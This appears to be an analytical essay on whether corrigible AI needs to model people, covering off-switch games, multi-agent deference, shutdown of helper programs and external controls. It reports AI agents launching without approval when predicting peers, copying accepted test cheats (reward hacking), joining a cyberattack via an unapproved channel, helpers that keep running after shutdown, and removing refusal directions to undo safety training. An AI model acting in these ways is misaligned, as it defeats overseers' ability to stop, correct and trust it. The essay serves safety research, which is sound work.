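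The exception for short-sighted agents leaves designers one way to build AI that does not model people. Suppose a robot's only goal is to avoid having its off switch pressed in the next minute, and it dusts instead of vacuuming. Its choice shows that it treats dusting as less likely to lead to a press. It would behave the same way whether the probabilities were 1% and 2% or 60% and 90%. Such a robot needs to rank its actions, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely any response is. However, it can't be relied on for a repair that takes ten steps.

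The 2026 extension by Cifuentes rules out another possible way to avoid modelling people, which is to have the agent act partly at random. The result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that could fail half the time might make every either-or choice by coin toss, and its choices would then reveal nothing. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For sequences of 201 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error for an event with an even chance rises from about 0.05 to 0.08. For a press that happens one time in a thousand, it rises from about 0.003 to 0.02, which is twenty times the probability of the press.

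Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the household robot can aim either for a press on the next occasion or for several occasions in a row without one. If a perfect robot chooses three occasions without a press over one press, but chooses one press over four occasions without, the probability of a press must be between 0.28 and 0.32, so two choices are enough to estimate it to within about 0.02.

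None of this shows that the robot represents its owner's mind. It may predict her as it would a faulty fuse, from how often she has pressed the switch after each of its actions. Cifuentes' result for partly hidden environments may extend to the owner's beliefs, which the robot can't see, but it assumes that the agent can reach goals defined in terms of the hidden facts. Cifuentes points out that the agent may reach such a goal without knowing that it has. An agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe may not need to know anything about the hidden facts. Cifuentes adds that this result might fail if the agent lost points for being slow.

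A robot could therefore learn to clean the floor without being switched off, and never represent what its owner believes. An instruction such as "Explain the fault so that she understands it" is different, because success depends on what is in her mind. This supports Shah's view that the task matters most. An AI that only has to work in a simulated world of proteins needs no model of people, but one that carries out ordinary requests in a home probably needs one.

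A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* describes a design in which one part learns how the environment changes and a separate part models other agents, so that the AI can predict how its partners will respond. In principle, designers could leave out the second part. The AI would then coordinate less well with people, and the first part might still learn something about how they think if it observed enough of their behaviour. ToMnet, for example, learned to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs although nobody had programmed it with the idea of a belief.

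Overseers could also use the theorem to test whether an agent can predict people when it isn't supposed to, by querying its policy as Richens and colleagues describe. A positive result would be informative, but a negative one would prove little, because an agent may know a great deal about its environment and still plan too badly for the method to recover that knowledge.

### What the overseer has to model

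The good regulator theorem was an earlier attempt to prove that control requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator meant to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle of flight and the wind vary from shot to shot, and the hunter has to compensate for both to hit the bird every time.

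They measure success by entropy, which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. If a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same situation, and the two lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favouring the action whose outcome is more common overall. For example, moving from a 60–40 split between outcomes to 70–30 lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. A regulator that mixes such actions is therefore not the best possible. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, mixing them has no benefit, so the regulator can drop one. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state of the system.

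Conant and Ashby call that rule a model of the system. They accept that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but describe these regulators as unnecessarily complex.

When people control an AI, the regulator is the overseer and the system is the AI. If the theorem applies at all, it concerns what the overseer needs to know about the AI, and doesn't imply that the AI must know anything about the overseer. Even of the overseer, it requires very little. A timer that cuts a robot's power at ten every night counts as a model in the theorem's sense, because the outcome is the same whatever the robot is doing and so has zero entropy. Low entropy also means only that the outcome is consistent, and a consistent outcome can be harmful.

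*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's assumptions are very unlikely to hold in real settings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) offer a replacement that needs fewer assumptions. They prove that whenever an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new information arrives. The theorem applies, for example, to a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees.

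The replacement covers more cases, but its notion of a model is just as weak for this purpose. The beliefs are part of an observer's description of the system, so another observer might attribute different ones, and they can be trivial. By this standard, an owner who successfully controls a robot has a model of it, and a robot that successfully keeps a house in order has a model of the house and everyone in it. To learn whether the robot could manipulate its owner, someone would have to find out which of her reactions it can predict.

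### Taking theory of mind out of a language model

Language models have already learned a lot about people from the enormous amounts of human writing they are trained on, so applying the proposal to them would mean removing that knowledge while keeping the rest. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's theory of mind depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

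The researchers first found the parameters that most affected a model's answers to stories about what characters believe, then excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text. They overwrote the remainder, around 0.001% of the model, with the average value of the other parameters. This lowered the average score on a set of theory-of-mind stories from 66.9% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.6% to 50.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same kind had no effect.

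The changes also damaged other abilities. Most of the models got worse at a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, and at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one. Wu and colleagues traced this to the method these models use to track word positions. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this method, didn't show this weakness, and its score on the stories rose slightly.

The scores on individual stories suggest that the researchers had damaged the models' ability to follow a story more than any specific understanding of minds. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 92.5% to 65% on one set of stories in which somebody has told the character the truth, so there is no false belief to work out. One version of Llama improved from 87.5% to 96% on a set of false-belief stories, but fell from 41% to 17% on stories in which the character had looked inside the container. Yi and colleagues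 similarly found that models often fail such tests because they lose track of events.

This is weak evidence that theory of mind can't be removed without damaging other abilities. Wu and colleagues reported the setting that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, and a setting chosen to preserve other abilities might have done less damage. But they had tried to preserve general language ability, and the models still lost some of it.

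A later experiment did find a clean separation, but between a model's theory of mind and its claims to be conscious. Safety training teaches chatbots not to make such claims. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, asked whether it also weakens their theory of mind, since in people attributing a mind to oneself seems to be related to attributing minds to others. In three small models, they removed the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests, which undid much of the effect of safety training.

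The models then attributed more of a mind to machines. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings rose by about 2.3 points for chatbots and 2.1 points for robots and other technology. They also became more likely to describe themselves as conscious. Their scores on three tests of theory of mind did not change significantly, although a fall of about 4 points on HiToM, the test of nested beliefs, was close to significant. The same difference was measured inside one of the models, where safety training had made the representation of attributing minds more opposed to that of safety, but had left the relation between safety and theory of mind almost unchanged.

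Even this separation had side effects. Models with their safety training intact attributed less of a mind to animals than people do, although there was no safety reason for this.

Kim and colleagues' result is encouraging for developers who want a chatbot that understands its users without claiming to be conscious. The proposal to do without human models instead requires an AI that keeps its knowledge of physics and language but loses the ability to predict people. Safety training left that ability intact, so a chatbot that denies having a mind may be just as good at working out what its overseer believes.

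## An AI under human control among other AI agents

A household robot doesn't need to predict what the neighbour's robot will do in order to stop when its owner tells it to. But other AI agents can attack the robot, send it messages, work for it or set it an example, and any of these can weaken the owner's control. If the robot defers to its owner only because it expects to do better by waiting for her, whether it waits can also depend on what it expects of the other agents.

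### A defender, an attacker and a supervisor

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extended the off-switch game to several agents. One version has an attacker, a defender and a human supervisor. The attacker chooses between two moves and doesn't know that anyone is advising the defender. The defender can make either of two moves itself or ask the supervisor, who knows the payoffs and has seen what the attacker did. The defender knows only the probabilities of the possible payoffs, and believes the supervisor picks the better move with probability p and the worse one otherwise.

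Suppose the defender guards a company's network against an attack on the customer database. It can cut the internet connection or filter the traffic. It thinks there is a 0.7 probability that cutting the connection is worth 4 and filtering 2, and a 0.3 probability that these values are reversed. Cutting the connection at once is therefore worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 on average, and filtering is worth 2.6. If asking leads the defender to the better action with probability p, asking is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p on average, so the defender asks only if p is above 0.7.

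The defender may also be unsure what the attacker will do. If the attack is on the mail server instead, cutting the connection is worth 3 and filtering is worth 1 in both situations. The defender then already knows the better move, and a supervisor who sometimes errs can only make things worse. If q is the probability of an attack on the database, the defender asks only if

p > 1 − 0.3q.

When q is 0.5, the supervisor has to be right more than 85% of the time. The defender's prediction about another AI therefore affects how reliable its supervisor must be before it defers to her.

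Dable-Heath and colleagues proved the general form of this condition, which holds whatever strategy the defender expects from the attacker. As in the original off-switch game, doubt about the better move is enough to make the defender ask a supervisor who is always right, but not one who chooses at random. The researchers expect defenders to defer less when there are more attackers and more possible moves, because the supervisor's answer then gives them less information. The payoffs are a crude picture of a cyberattack, since the attacker and the defender both do best with the same outcome in the likelier of the two situations above.

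In another version, two robots serve the same human and either can ask her for guidance. When the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases a robot asks more often as the human becomes *less* reliable. If a company trained its supervisors better, its robots could therefore consult them less.

### Two agents that would each wait alone

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, showed that agents that each defer when alone may stop deferring when they work together. In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by an AI agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If both run, they split the budget 40 to 60. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes the wrong choice. The first agent expects these payoffs:

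| First agent's move | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait for the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first prefers to wait. Otherwise the first prefers to launch, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent also does best to launch if the first one does. The only stable pair of moves is for both to launch without asking.

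An agent that ignored its colleague would have waited, so predicting the colleague's behaviour weakened the manager's control. This happened partly because the manager makes mistakes. If she always chose the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than launching.

Agrawal and colleagues proved that the problem disappears when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it can't change which is best. But small departures can matter. In one of their examples, an agent defers as long as it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so it defers at 0.4. If the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, its action adds 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it stops deferring.

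An earlier version of the paper describes two nations whose AI systems defend against cyberattacks, each under its own human overseers. Agrawal and colleagues give each system a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Suppose a system assigns probability r to the other acting. Waiting is then worth 6 − 4r and acting is worth 4 − r, so it waits only if r is below two-thirds. Developers who build in the worst assumptions about a rival's system may therefore make their own system less obedient.

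### Instructions that come through another agent

Suppose the neighbour's robot tells the household robot, "Your owner wants the back door left unlocked." A robot that does whatever it is told is easy to redirect, but its owner doesn't control it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one.

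The robot can handle this message without predicting the neighbour's robot if its designers require every instruction to carry a digital signature that only the owner's phone can produce. This works less well when she has allowed other programs to give instructions for her. If a forged email causes her calendar program to order the door unlocked, the signature will be valid even though she never wanted the door unlocked. To catch the mistake, the robot has to check with her or notice that the order is out of character for her.

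Training can also make agents too ready to follow one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents joined in a cyberattack on another company and coordinated through an unapproved channel. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes one important cause was training agents to work under an orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to other agents. This explanation is plausible, but outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

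Even when every sender is genuine, the developer, the company deploying the agent and the user may give conflicting orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that somebody has to decide whose interests come first, which is not a purely technical question. Predicting what each party will do doesn't answer that question.

### Helpers that keep working

Suppose the owner asks her robot to get the garden ready for a party, and the robot starts a second program to drive the mower. When she presses the robot's off switch, the robot stops but the mower keeps going. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* states a formal requirement that rules this out. Every helper an agent starts must shut down on request, leave the off switch alone, and start only helpers that meet the same requirement. This must hold at every later step, so it also covers the helpers' own helpers.

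Nayebi's agent meets the requirement by passing its own values on to each helper. It has five scores: for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can justify acting without approval. For example, suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and the weights are, in the same order, 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. The most the agent could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task is 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 10 = 145 points, so it waits for approval.

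This comparison doesn't include the human's error rate or a forecast of what other agents will do. Two advertising agents built this way would both wait for the manager, even if each expected the other to launch.

Nayebi also gives a guarantee for tasks with many rounds, which allows for errors in how the agent learns its values, but it covers very few cases. The theorem assumes safety margins larger than anything the agent could gain later, and the weights can provide these only if the agent values each round at less than a ninth of the one before. The bound on the chance of failure then grows more than ninefold with each added round, if the errors stay the same size. Passing on the values is still a sensible requirement, but the theorem doesn't show that a helper would stay controllable over a long task.

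Inheritance also fails if somebody hacks a helper and overwrites its values. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can determine, for every hacked agent, whether it will ever break the requirements. For instance, an attacker could make the helper misbehave only if a certain calculation finishes, and no method can determine for every calculation whether it will finish. But an auditor can efficiently check an agent over a limited number of steps, so a company could approve a helper for a short run and then check it again.

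A simpler safeguard is a permission that expires. The mower could need a new code every five minutes to keep running, sent by a transmitter that the owner's off switch also shuts down. Nobody then has to predict what the mower will do, though it may run for up to five minutes after she presses the switch. Neither safeguard would apply if the robot had asked the neighbour's robot to mow the lawn, because the owner's robot didn't create that one and can't set its permissions.

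### Agents that copy a cheat

Other agents can also change an agent's behaviour just by letting it see their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and recorded the plan for each experiment before running it. Each agent received a programming problem whose tests included a faulty one, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

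When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submitted code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results for other models varied widely. When the record contained one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

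Catching the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the rate of copying only from 96% to 68%.

The copying didn't require agents to predict their teammates. The record gave them working code, and the "accepted" label, which agents often cited in their written reasoning, seemed to act as permission. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated with an empty record and no such sentence.

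Some models copied a cheat less often when they were told why it had passed. Adding a note that the test was faulty lowered the rate of copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but ended at only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In team experiments, the same warning worked much less well when the cheat was labelled "accepted" in the record, with 82% of agents cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

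The effect doesn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But among agents that got a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record.

A company that tested Luna only on its own would badly underestimate how often it breaks this rule in a team. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They don't show whether agents would also copy a teammate that ignored an order to stop.

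### What an agent gains by predicting its partners

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* lists six ways agents can fail together even when one organisation controls them all. One is "deficient theory of mind", in which agents act on wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do.

An organisation can test for this weakness by having agents predict what the others will do next and scoring the predictions. Suppose a stockroom agent orders printer paper on 60% of days. Today the shelf is empty, but a false delivery notice has led the stockroom agent to believe that the paper has arrived. A second agent, which knows all this, states the probability that the stockroom agent will order paper today. Its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for an order, 0 for none).

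The stockroom agent orders nothing. If the second agent looked only at the empty shelf and gave an order a probability of 0.9, its penalty is 0.81. Predicting the average, 0.6, would have brought a penalty of 0.36, and allowing for the stockroom agent's false belief and predicting 0.1 would have brought one of 0.01. An agent that keeps scoring worse than the average prediction has a poor model of the other agents. But scoring better doesn't show that an agent uses its predictions when it acts, and language models often failed to do so in tests with stories.

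Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, compared agents with and without a model of other agents (theory of mind) on a grid of nine squares. In one task, two agents started in opposite corners and had to swap places. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route, collided in the middle and got stuck permanently. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted that the other would go through the middle, so it went around. In the other task, both agents knew where one apple was. Without theory of mind, both went there and only one could eat. When one agent had theory of mind, it left the known apple to the other and found another elsewhere.

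An agent with theory of mind keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to its partner. It first considers what the partner would do given the partner's beliefs, then works out its own best reply and what each of them would see next. In the task where two agents swap places, the agents without theory of mind expected each other to move at random, so they were easy to outperform. A rule that everyone keeps to the right could also have prevented the collision, but neither agent could have used it to decide which apple to leave.

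In *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026), each agent learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its own actions, where it can check the answer, and then applies the same method to other agents. In simulated battles with limited training, teams of these agents had a 54% higher win rate than teams using existing methods in which each agent also works without central information. The method assumes that other agents act much as the agent itself would, which may not be true of agents from another developer.

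These are gains in performance, and none of the experiments tested whether people could stop the agents.

### Rules, identities and permissions

Designers can instead put the safeguards outside the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside an agent, so regulators should turn to gates and permissions that limit in advance what the agent can do, and require external layers of control that work without its cooperation.

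A fixed rule, such as always waiting for the manager, would have kept the advertising agents under control whatever they predicted about each other. Under the same rule, the network defender would have to leave an attack unanswered while its supervisor was asleep. Writing a rule into the instructions may not be enough, since all of Vaid's agents had instructions that forbade cheating. Vaid suggests enforcing the rule outside the agents, by labelling code "accepted" only after it has passed hidden tests. It is still unclear whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

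Verified identities prevent a stranger's robot from posing as the owner, but they don't stop an agent from following a bad example. Vaid's agents copied cheats from genuine teammates.

Permissions restrict an agent even when another agent has misled it. A robot that cannot open the front door won't let a burglar in, however convincing the message it receives. But permissions apply to one action at a time, and several harmless-looking actions can add up to something harmful. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to split a spying operation into harmless-looking tasks and had separate Claude agents carry them out. An agent could follow every rule about its own task without knowing what the others were doing. Stopping such an operation requires working out what the tasks are for. A separate monitor that sees all the agents' work could do this, so the agents themselves would not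 have to predict one another.
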